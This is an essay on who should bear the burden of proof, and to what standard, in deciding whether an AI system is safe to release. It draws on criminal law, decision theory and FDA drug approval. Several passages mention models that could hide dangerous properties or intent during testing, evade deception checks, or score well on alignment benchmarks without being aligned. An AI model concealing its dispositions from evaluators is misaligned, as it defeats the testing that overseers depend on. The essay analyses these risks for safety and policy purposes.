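# Burdens and Standards of Proof for Judging AI Systems Safe

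## What burdens and standards of proof are, and why criminal courts set them as they do

In law, a burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and whoever carries it loses if the matter stays in doubt. A standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before accepting the claim. Courts need both because they have to reach a verdict even when nobody can be certain what happened. The people who decide whether to release an advanced AI system face a similar difficulty, because they must choose even though no set of tests can remove every doubt about how it will behave. So someone has to decide who must prove what about the system's safety, and how strong the proof must be.

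The main argument for placing that duty on developers is based on reasoning from criminal law. Criminal courts make the accuser prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. With powerful AI systems, the worse mistake may be releasing a dangerous one. How far the legal reasoning applies to AI depends on what the legal rules do and why courts adopted them.

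### The two parts of the burden

Suppose a customer slips in a café and sues the owner, claiming that the floor was wet. She brings the claim, so she carries the burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to consider the question. If she shows only that she fell, the judge can end the case without sending it to the jury. If a witness testifies to a puddle, she has met this burden, and the owner would be wise to respond with evidence such as a cleaning record. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard. It stays with her throughout, so she loses if the jurors find the evidence evenly balanced.

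Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, said in *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law uses the burden of proof to resolve doubt, because a court cannot find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden fails to meet it, the court treats the fact as not having happened. Moving the burden can therefore reverse a result even if the evidence stays the same. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to claims for black lung benefits, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. In *Greenwich Collieries*, the US Supreme Court described this as essentially shifting the burden of persuasion to whoever opposed the claim.

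Who bears the burden matters more as the standard rises. In the café case, it decides the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under a very demanding standard, the party with the burden can lose even when its claim is much more likely true than false.

### Three standards, mostly without numbers

American courts use three standards of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court placed along a continuum in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). The lowest, the balance of probabilities (in American usage, the preponderance of the evidence), requires a claim to be more likely true than false. It governs ordinary lawsuits over money, where the two sides share the risk of a mistake roughly equally. The middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, requires a firm belief that the claim is true. Courts use it where someone stands to lose more than money, such as in cases of alleged fraud, deportation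 or, as in *Addington*, confinement in a mental hospital. The highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, applies largely to crimes. It puts almost the whole risk of error on society, which will sometimes have to let a guilty person go.

English law does not use the middle standard. Lord Carswell observed in 2008 that the common law recognises only two standards, according to the legal blog post *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008). The title comes from Lord Hoffmann's illustration that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in a London park was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian dog, because lionesses are much rarer there, even though the standard is the same. How much evidence a claim needs thus depends on how plausible it was to begin with, as well as on the standard.

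Courts usually refuse to turn these phrases into numbers, and many refuse to explain the highest standard at all. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) collect rulings in which federal appeal judges held that "reasonable doubt" requires no definition. Illinois tells its trial judges not to define it. The federal judge Jon Newman (2019), in *Taking “Beyond a Reasonable Doubt” Seriously*, called such restrictions astonishing, because jurors without a definition may give the accused far less protection than the law requires.

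Judges seem to have figures in mind. When Rita James Simon sent a questionnaire to 1,200 of them, the median answer put proof beyond reasonable doubt at 8.8 out of 10. Newman would tell jurors to convict only if their certainty reached at least 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, though he thinks appeal courts today would be unlikely to approve a number. He objects to the word "probability" because jurors would understand it in different ways, but his own scale of certainty seems to have the same problem. Experiments with mock jurors, some by Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton, support using numbers of some kind. When standards were defined only in words, verdicts did not differ consistently from one standard to the next. Percentages made the verdicts more consistent.

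### Comparing the two errors

The best-known reason for the criminal standard comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". John Fortescue had said twenty in about 1470, Matthew Hale said five in the seventeenth century, and Benjamin Franklin later said a hundred. They agreed that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, but gave very different impressions of how much worse. None of them calculated his number, although some modern judges have read Blackstone's ten as requiring slightly more than 90 per cent certainty.

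A fuller argument appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970). A New York judge had found that a twelve-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the evidence did not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. But New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, so the judge sent the boy to a training school, where he could have stayed for six years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding explicitly for the first time that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, and that children have the same protection as adults.

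Justice John Harlan agreed with the result and wrote separately to explain how a society should choose a standard of proof. People who hear evidence about a past event can only form a belief about what probably happened, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. A criminal court can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and the standard of proof affects how often it makes each mistake. If courts lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence, they would acquit fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones. The choice of standard should therefore reflect how much harm each mistake does. In a private suit for money, Harlan thought, a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no worse than a mistaken verdict for the other, so "more likely than not" is enough. He thought convicting an innocent person was far worse than acquitting a guilty one, so the state must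 meet a much higher standard in a criminal trial.

Harlan's reasoning applies to any yes-or-no decision under uncertainty in which one mistake is worse than the other. Justice William Brennan's opinion for the majority gave further reasons that are more specific to punishment. Defendants who are convicted may lose their liberty and will certainly be stigmatized, and the criminal law loses its moral force if people wonder whether courts are condemning the innocent.

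Harlan conceded that the names of the standards are vague, and he quoted John Wigmore, an authority on the law of evidence, who had remarked that no one has found a way to measure the intensity of human belief. But Harlan pointed out that the trial judge in the boy's case had told two standards apart, finding guilt under the lower one while admitting that he was not convinced under the higher.

Another difficulty for Harlan's approach is that courts do not adjust the standard to the stakes in every kind of case. According to Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008), Baroness Hale said in the 2008 decision on children in care that the standard stays the same however grave the allegation and however serious the consequences. This may conflict with Harlan's approach less than it seems to, because in care cases a court can make a terrible mistake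 either way, by leaving a child with an abuser or by taking a child from innocent parents. If those harms are about equal, Harlan's reasoning also leads to the balance of probabilities. Public opinion is a bigger problem for his argument. Polls in the United States have found that most people regard false convictions and false acquittals as equally bad, so the value judgement he attributed to society as a whole is at least open to dispute.

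### Whitman's rival history

James Whitman, a legal historian at Yale, argues in History News Network's *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?*, a summary of his book on the subject, that the phrase entered English trials to make conviction easier and not, as usually thought, primarily to protect the accused. Medieval Christian doctrine held that a judge who imposed death or mutilation while in doubt about guilt committed a mortal sin. A person in doubt had to take the safer way, which was not to act. English jurors, who had the duty of giving the verdict, faced the same danger, and Whitman writes that by the late eighteenth century many dreaded having innocent blood on their hands. In his account, judges reassured jurors that they could convict without risking damnation by telling them that only *reasonable* doubts counted.

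The timing is the hardest to explain. The earliest recorded examples come from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in the 1780s. Whitman suggests that jurors needed more coaxing to convict then because the American Revolution had stopped Britain from shipping convicts to the colonies, which made a bloodless punishment less likely. Thomas Gallanis, whose research Whitman used for this point, finds the link unproven in *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial* (2009). The printed reports of Old Bailey trials became much more detailed just then, so the instruction may be older than its first appearance in them. England also had other bloodless punishments, such as hard labour on prison ships in the Thames. Gallanis thinks the phrase was more probably connected to the growing role of lawyers in felony trials. In a 1784 arson case that he quotes, the judge told the jury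 that a reasonable doubt ought to decide the matter in the prisoner's favour, which sounds much like protection for the accused.

Lawyers of the period disagreed about whom the phrase helped. Newman reports that defence counsel in the Irish treason trials of 1798 asked for it to raise the prosecution's burden, while some prosecutors wanted it because they feared having to remove all doubt. Either side could have been right, depending on how much proof a given jury had previously thought it needed.

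Harlan's argument does not depend on this history, since a rule can have a good justification that its first users never thought of. *Convictions*, a hostile review of Whitman's book in The New Republic, gives a reason for high standards that neither Whitman nor Harlan relied on. It argues that a high standard leads to greater investment in litigation, so courts convict fewer innocent people and acquit fewer guilty ones, provided the government pays for a proper defence of the poor. Harlan held the evidence fixed and treated the standard as a trade-off between wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. If a demanding standard also improves the evidence, it can reduce both, and a developer facing such a standard would have a similar reason to spend more on safety testing.

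### From a verdict to a release decision

The two possible mistakes in deciding whether to release an AI system are wrongful release, which means deploying a dangerous system, and wrongful refusal, which means withholding or delaying a safe one. Copying the criminal rule literally would mean treating the AI system as the accused, presuming it harmless, and releasing it unless critics proved it dangerous beyond reasonable doubt. Harlan's comparison supports the opposite approach if wrongful release is the worse mistake. So does the old maxim about the safer way, because not acting meant acquitting for a juror but means withholding the system for someone deciding on a release.

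The analogy is imperfect in several ways, though. A criminal court decides whether the accused did a particular thing, whereas a release decision depends on predicting future harm, often in situations that nobody has yet tried. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on this difference in *Addington*, where it declined to require the criminal standard for confining people who might be dangerous. It reasoned that the reasonable doubt standard suits "specific, knowable facts", and that a state might never be able to prove a prediction of danger beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer who must prove the *absence* of danger could face the same problem, and if no developer could meet the standard, it would amount to a ban on release.

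Refusing a release also sends no one to prison and gives no one a criminal record, though the developer loses revenue and the public loses or waits for the system's benefits, which may be considerable. Brennan's concerns about liberty and stigma are therefore no reason to presume an AI system innocent. A developer can usually come back later with better evidence, but a company can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

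A mistaken acquittal frees one person, while mistakenly releasing an unsafe AI system can expose millions of users to the same fault at once and harm people who never used it. The benefits of a safe system may spread just as widely, so scale alone does not determine whether releasing an unsafe system is worse than withholding a safe one.

AI release decisions also differ from criminal cases in who holds the evidence. Police and prosecutors have powers to search and question that the accused lacks. A developer seeking permission to release an AI system, by contrast, holds most of the evidence: the training records, the internal test results and the model itself. An outsider who had to prove the system dangerous would depend on the developer for access to it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) restates the usual legal starting point, that the party seeking relief bears the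 burden of proof. On that basis, the burden would fall on the developer if developers must ask permission before releasing a system, and on the regulator if regulators must ask a court to stop a release.

A rule for releasing AI systems has to settle six matters:

- The standard. How sure must the decision-maker be, and does the rule express this in words or as a number?
- The burden. Must the developer prove safety, or must objectors prove danger?
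- The claim. What exactly must the party with the burden show? It could be that the risk from a stated use stays below a set level. It could also be that the model has no dangerous intent, meaning a lasting disposition to pursue harmful ends, possibly hidden during tests. (The term does not presuppose consciousness.)
- The evidence. Which tests and records count, and how much can each of them establish?
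- The judge. Does the developer decide, or a regulator, or some outside body?
- The default in doubt. If the evidence runs out before it reaches the standard, does the system stay back, go out under restrictions, or go out anyway?

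## Setting the standard from the costs of the two errors

In *Winship*, Justice Harlan cited an article that explains how to calculate a standard of proof, though he did not calculate one himself. The article, law professor John Kaplan's "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968), uses decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to analyze verdicts. Alan Cullison published a similar analysis in 1969, and legal scholars have refined the idea since. The same calculation gives a standard for releasing AI systems, once someone has judged how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to withhold a safe one.

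### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose jurors think the accused is guilty with probability p. Count the harm of acquitting a guilty person as 1 unit and the harm of convicting an innocent person as n units. If the jurors convict, the accused is innocent with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is n(1 − p). If they acquit, the expected harm is p. Convicting does less expected harm when

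p > n(1 − p), which rearranges to p > n/(n + 1).

If both mistakes are equally bad, n is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Legal Probabilism* uses a ratio of 9 for criminal cases, which gives 90%. If Blackstone's ten is read as a ratio of costs, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

For an AI system, let q be the probability that it is dangerous. Count the loss from a wrongful refusal as 1 unit and the loss from a wrongful release as r units, so that r is the error-cost ratio. Each loss is the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same system. A wrongful refusal costs the benefits that people would have had, and a wrongful release costs the harm that a refusal would have prevented. Releasing has an expected loss of qr and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − q, so release is better when

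qr < 1 − q, which rearranges to q < 1/(1 + r).

The approval threshold is therefore 1/(1 + r). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule to AI models but states it in odds. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

Suppose a developer wants to publicly release M, a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability). After considering everything that affects either loss, the decision-maker judges that r is 999. The approval threshold for M is then 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If one in 1,000 models like M were dangerous, releasing all 1,000 would cause a loss of 999 units from the dangerous one. Withholding them all would cause the same loss, one unit for each of the 999 safe models, so the two choices are equally bad at 0.1%.

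| Error-cost ratio (r) | Approval threshold: highest acceptable probability of danger | How sure the decision-maker must be that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% |
| 999 (model M) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 99,999 | 0.001% | 99.999% |

A rule copied directly from the criminal courts would release M unless someone proved it dangerous with at least 91% confidence. If M were 90% likely to be dangerous, it would still be released, with an expected loss of 0.9 × 999, or about 899 units, against 0.1 units from withholding it. Moving the burden to the developer but keeping the 91% standard would not be enough, because the developer could meet it with a 9% probability of danger remaining, which is 90 times M's threshold.

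High stakes alone do not justify a strict standard. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number does not change which side outweighs the other. He also doubts that courts could work with very high standards. He thinks prosecutors could often meet a requirement of 95%, but 99% or more would be prohibitive in most cases. M's developer would have to meet a requirement of 99.9%.

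### Objections to using a formula

Many lawyers dislike this kind of calculation. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe concluded that its supporters had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are in law. He feared that jurors impressed by formulas would see their role as mechanical. But he wrote that a model like John Kaplan's would suit a lawmaker choosing standards for the whole trial system better than a jury deciding one case. Someone who writes a rule for AI releases is in the lawmaker's position.

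MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* (2012) includes another objection, that case-by-case calculation could lead to convicting a person known to be innocent. That would wrong the person regardless of the total benefit. Withholding an AI system punishes nobody, so the formula fits release decisions better than the trials for which Kaplan proposed it.

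Kaplan thought a rational system would vary the threshold with the crime and even with the particular defendant. By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) that courts must fix the standard in advance so that everyone knows how the risk of error will be divided. A release rule could do some of both by setting r in advance for each class of system. Developers would know what they had to prove, and a photo-sorting program would not have to meet the standard for model M.

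### Why the threshold does not fix the ratio of actual errors

Blackstone's maxim is about numbers of people, whereas the formula compares costs. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91% standard does not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. It may produce any ratio, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent.

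AI releases work the same way. Suppose r is 9, so the approval threshold is 10%, and developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. A test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and clears 90% of the safe ones, so 10 dangerous systems pass along with 810 safe ones. A system that passes is about 1% likely to be dangerous, so it is approved. Half of the 180 systems that fail are dangerous, so all 180 are rejected. The table adds a case with more dangerous systems and a case with no useful test.

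| Dangerous systems among 1,000 | Test | Wrongful releases | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% accurate | 10 | 90 |
| 400 | 90% accurate | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | none | 50 | 0 |

In the last case each system is 5% likely to be dangerous, which is below the threshold, so all 1,000 are released. Every error is then a wrongful release, which the rule counts as nine times worse than a wrongful withholding. Releasing them all is still the better choice, because the loss is 50 × 9, or 450 units, compared with 950 for withholding them all.

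DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is to aim for a particular ratio of errors. A regulator that finds more wrongful releases than wrongful refusals has not necessarily set the standard too low. It also cannot count wrongful refusals reliably, because nobody sees how a withheld system would have behaved. To reduce both kinds of error, the regulator needs better tests.

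### Deriving standards for drug trials

Medical researchers have tried to derive standards from error costs using real data. Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for different diseases, using a method that Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out in a working paper with the same title. (The FDA is the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs.)

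They assumed that a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and gave each possibility a 50% chance. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to the side effects, and rejecting a working drug leaves them with the disease. The researchers measured both harms on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death, using American data on deaths and disability in 2010. The side effects of medical treatment came to 0.07 per patient. Pancreatic cancer came to 0.71, but prostate cancer came to only 0.05, probably because doctors can already treat prostate cancer well.

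They also counted harm during the trial itself. Some participants take a useless drug, and each extra participant makes everyone else wait slightly longer for a working one. The researchers then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest total expected harm. They did this for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States, including these five:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Participants in each group |
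|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues put the best significance level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the conventional 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a typical trial at the 2.5% level would be best for a disease with a severity of about 0.02 to 0.04, which is at or below that of the mildest of the 25 diseases.

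These percentages are the chance that a useless drug passes, whereas the approval threshold applies to the probability, after the trial, that a particular drug is useless. The release formula connects the two. For pancreatic cancer the cost ratio is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1, so the FDA should approve a drug unless it is more than about 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer the ratio is 1.4 and the threshold is about 42%. The threshold is higher for pancreatic cancer because dying patients with no other treatment lose little by trying a drug that fails.

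The results depend on some rough assumptions. Every drug gets the same side-effect score and the same 50% chance of working, although the researchers say that data from earlier trials could improve both. AI developers and regulators have nothing like these health statistics, so any figure for r is mostly a matter of judgement. They can still copy the method by publishing the costs they assume, so that critics can dispute particular numbers, and by letting the standard vary between kinds of system.

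Whoever sets r may also have reasons to get it wrong. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece that welcomes the drug study, argues that the FDA leans towards refusal because newspapers write about people killed by a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard". An AI developer that decides for itself is likely to lean towards release, since it earns money from a release and other people would bear much of the harm. The ratio in the formula should reflect losses to society as a whole, whoever makes the decision.

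### Effects on conduct before the decision

The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of systems awaiting a decision. Kaplow's main argument is that the standard of proof also changes what people do beforehand. If courts punish on weaker evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage useful ones, because innocent people fear mistaken punishment. For example, doctors who worry about malpractice suits may avoid high-risk patients. Kaplow thinks the best standard depends on the size of these two effects, which have almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is more likely than not to be liable. He would accept quite weak evidence where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and there is little useful activity to discourage.

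A stricter standard can even increase the number of wrongful convictions. If it deters fewer crimes, the police have more crimes to investigate and bring more innocent suspects to court. This increase may outweigh the lower chance that each suspect is convicted. Kaplow considers this plausible in some settings but does not claim that it is usual.

Kaplow treats permission for future conduct, such as licences and drug approvals, separately. He agrees that the threshold for granting it should depend on the harms, the benefits and how common the harmful cases are, much as it does when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. A driving examiner should be much surer of someone who wants to carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver. But many of these decisions also affect what people do beforehand. The standard for approving drugs, for example, affects which drugs companies try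 to develop, so Kaplow would count these effects along with the direct benefits and harms of each decision.

AI releases are a mixed case of this kind. A developer decides what to build, and how carefully to test it, long before it asks for permission. A demanding standard might lead the developer to spend more on safety or abandon a risky design. It might also make a small company give up on a safe product because it could not afford the tests. The threshold of 1/(1 + r) leaves these effects out, and including them could raise or lower the threshold. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011) lists product launches among the private decisions that need a standard of proof, so a company deciding on its own releases faces the same problem.

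*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) examines how the FDA's standard of proof affects which drugs companies test. It assumes that companies know more about their drugs than the FDA does and pay for a trial only if they expect to profit. It puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $50 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company with a useless drug profits on average from running the trial when the drug has more than a 5% chance of passing by luck. If approval is worth $10 billion, a chance above 0.5% is enough. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) accordingly suggests that the FDA might loosen its standard for less lucrative drugs.

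For AI, this reasoning supports stricter tests where a release would earn far more than the tests cost. Otherwise, developers with models of doubtful safety have good reason to submit them anyway, and more of the systems awaiting a decision will be dangerous.

### Whether refusal could be the worse mistake

Some writers think r is small for advanced AI because withholding it would do so much harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about the dangers of AI, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery but is also in danger without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He thinks it could also help people avoid wars and defend themselves against engineered diseases.

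In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence would lower the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy unless it is more than 97% likely to kill everyone. In the release formula, r is about 0.03, because a wrongful launch loses 40 years of life and a wrongful refusal forgoes 1,360. If superintelligence added only 20 years, r would be 2 and the threshold would fall to 33%.

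The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, but a regulator who refuses a system usually only delays it. In Bostrom's model about one person in 40 dies each year, so the average person loses about 34 years of expected life to a year's delay. If that year is long enough to find and repair whatever is dangerous, launching the dangerous system immediately loses nearly all of the 1,400 years, so r is about 40 and the approval threshold is about 2.4%. If researchers found the danger but could never repair it, r would be only slightly above 1. The threshold therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers can achieve during the delay.

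Bostrom's fuller models allow for delay. In them, the best choice is to launch as soon as possible when the initial risk is low, and to wait for up to several years in most other cases. He recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A threshold of 3% corresponds to an r of about 32, and is much stricter than 97% but far more lenient than M's threshold.

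Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, which could make r enormous. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a forum post that disputes this reasoning, says supporters of delay treat the harm to people alive today as negligible compared with a reduction in extinction risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Better evidence about AI would not settle how much future people should count.

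The possible benefits of superintelligence are also a poor guide to the benefits of most releases. Withholding one more chatbot for six months does the public little harm if similar ones are already available. A dangerous model may also do only minor harm before someone notices and shuts it down. The loss from a wrongful release should be an average over its possible outcomes, so r is lower if such releases would rarely lead to catastrophe.

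Less careful rivals are another reason to doubt a high ratio. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition already encourages AI companies to race ahead at the expense of thorough safety work. Refusing a careful developer prevents nothing if a rival soon releases a system that does the same harm. Suppose r would be 999 without rivals, but there is a 90% chance that a rival will cause the harm anyway. Refusal then prevents the harm only one time in ten, so r falls to about 100 and the threshold rises to about 1%. r would fall to 1 only if the harm from a rival were about 99.9% certain.

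The ratio falls further if the careful developer's system would have helped people defend themselves, for example by finding security flaws before attackers do. A rule that covered every developer would remove most of the argument about rivals, although one country's rule may not apply to companies abroad.

For many AI systems, r is probably near 1. A faulty program for sorting holiday photos does little harm, and its maker can withdraw it the same day. The ratio may be well below 1 when refusal leaves people with something worse, as it does for patients with pancreatic cancer. This is likely true of an update that repairs a serious fault in a widely used model, because withholding it keeps the faulty version running. The case for a high r is strongest when a model could cause widespread and permanent harm and its benefits would still be available after a short delay.

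### Treating a loss as infinite

Treating human extinction as an infinite loss would set the approval threshold at zero. No developer could meet that threshold, because no test can reduce the probability of danger to exactly zero. A one-in-a-billion risk would also count the same as a one-in-two risk, so better evidence would make no difference to the decision.

Refusing the new system would not be acceptable either, because a world without it still has some chance of extinction from war, disease or another developer's AI. Both choices would have an infinite expected loss, so the formula could not rank them. Bostrom mentions a similar problem in a footnote, that under more exotic assumptions people's expected lifespan may be infinite both with and without superintelligence.

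A decision-maker who thinks extinction is overwhelmingly bad can use a very large finite number instead. If r is 99,999, the threshold is 0.001%, and evidence can still in principle show that a system is safe enough. But an error of 0.001 percentage points in the estimated probability of danger can then reverse the decision.

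## Deciding who carries the burden

A demanding standard of proof restrains developers only if they have to meet it. In *Shifting the burden of proof* (April 2023), Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, objected that some people who test AI models expected testers to find evidence of danger and assumed a model was safe if the testers found none. Some had said that companies should be free to deploy any model that ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, could not show to be dangerous. Wasil wanted developers to give positive evidence of safety instead, and a government body, or one the government approves, to review it.

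Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and testers catch half of the dangerous ones without raising any false alarms. They clear 975 models, and 25 of them (about 2.6%) are dangerous. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the approval threshold is a 1% chance of danger, so the tests have not shown that any of the 975 is safe enough. A rule that relies on testers to find danger would allow the release of all 975, while Wasil's rule would block them all, including the 950 safe ones, until someone produces better evidence. Real testers do not know what share of the dangers they miss. Wasil doubted that tests would ever detect nearly all of them, partly because a model might hide its dangerous properties.

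*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes requiring developers to present positive evidence that risk is below a set level. Regulators would list the catastrophes that concern them and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would then have to show that each probability is below its limit, using evidence about the model, its training and their own working practices.

The paper points out that regulators often require positive evidence of safety even for infants' cribs. It also treats poor understanding as a source of risk in itself. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had eroded seals on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, wrote that the earlier flights were no guarantee that the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. Similarly, if nobody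 can explain why a model passes its tests, the results don't guarantee that it will be safe later.

### Why developers might carry it

Some of the reasons people give for making developers carry the burden justify only a burden of production. The burden of persuasion, under which developers lose if the matter stays in doubt, needs more justification.

The simplest reason for putting the burden on developers is that they create the risk and profit from it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, takes this view in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), which says that companies that release AI systems should have to prove that those systems work as claimed and deserve trust. This fairness argument supports giving developers the burden of persuasion. If the evidence doesn't settle the question and someone has to lose,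 it is fairer for the loser to be the company that chose the risk than the public, which did not.

But the makers of many ordinary products also create risks, and the law often lets them pay compensation afterwards. The fairness argument therefore justifies a burden before release only where paying later is not enough. The law professors Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that some harms from AI are too serious for compensation, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Someone also has to give a reason to think that a type of system is dangerous before the burden applies, or the rule would cover even harmless systems such as pocket calculators.

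Developers also hold the evidence. Wasil expected independent testers to have less money, less expertise and poorer access to the newest models than the companies they examined. This advantage justifies only a burden of production. Once a company has handed over its records and let outsiders run their own tests, both sides can see the same evidence, so the company's earlier advantage is no reason to make it lose if doubt remains.

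*Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) argues that in copyright disputes over AI models trained on the output of earlier models, the developer should have to persuade the court that its model is free of copied material, because only the developer has the records of the model's origins. That is reasonable where a company knows the answer and could conceal it. It is less convincing for dangerous intent, because the developer may not know whether its model has any.

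The burden of proof also affects how much evidence companies produce. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), drug companies have a strong motive to obey the law because they cannot enter the market without approval, whereas big technology firms often budget for fines each year. A company with only a burden of production could run a modest set of tests and stop. If it also had to persuade a regulator, it would have reason to keep testing until the regulator was convinced, as long as the tests cost less than the release was worth.

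This works only if more testing can settle the question. If it can't, companies will spend their money on whatever impresses the regulator. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Wasil's post *Reframing the burden of proof* quoted AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's description of this danger. He warned that checking a model for deception means competing with a capable adversary trying to escape detection, which may be harder than training a model that does not deceive. If regulators adopted weak tests and everyone treated a pass as proof of safety, it might become nearly impossible to get companies to do the more important work. Another commenter suggested that regulators should also accept evidence about how a developer trained its model.

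Wasil's main reason is that people should wait when thin evidence leaves them unsure, because AI might permanently destroy or disempower humanity, whereas caution would delay its benefits by a few years or decades. This directly supports the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses when there is doubt. The argument's strength depends on how much more harm would come from wrongly releasing a system than from wrongly withholding it, so thin evidence is no reason to withhold a program that sorts photos.

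If everyone accepts a numerical threshold, it makes little difference who carries the burden of persuasion. A developer who must show that a model is at least 99% likely to be safe faces the same test as an objector who must show that it is more than 1% likely to be dangerous. The burden matters when people cannot agree on a probability or have too little evidence to estimate one, which is common with frontier models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that AI systems will work against human control as they become more powerful. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but Cotra finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on the benchmarks.

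### Drugs and nuclear reactors

American drug law puts both burdens on the applicant. Under *Sec. 355. New drugs*, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The company must send the government full reports of its investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness, details of the drug's ingredients and manufacture, samples, and proposed labels. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a case about the drug Cothyrobal, a federal appeals court stated that the drug's sponsor carries the burden of showing that it is safe and effective.

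The court explained in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson* that officials may refuse a drug because they have too little information to determine whether it is safe. They do not have to find that it is harmful. Wasil wants the same approach for AI, with missing evidence treated as a reason to wait.

Under the 1938 Act, a company had to apply before selling a new drug, but the application took effect unless the government stopped it. In 1962 Congress required explicit approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) explains that the FDA must also withdraw an earlier approval if substantial evidence of effectiveness is lacking. A company's burden therefore continues after its drug is on sale. To refuse an application, the FDA must give the applicant written notice and offer a hearing on whether it has grounds to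 refuse, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Refusal to approve an application* (2012).

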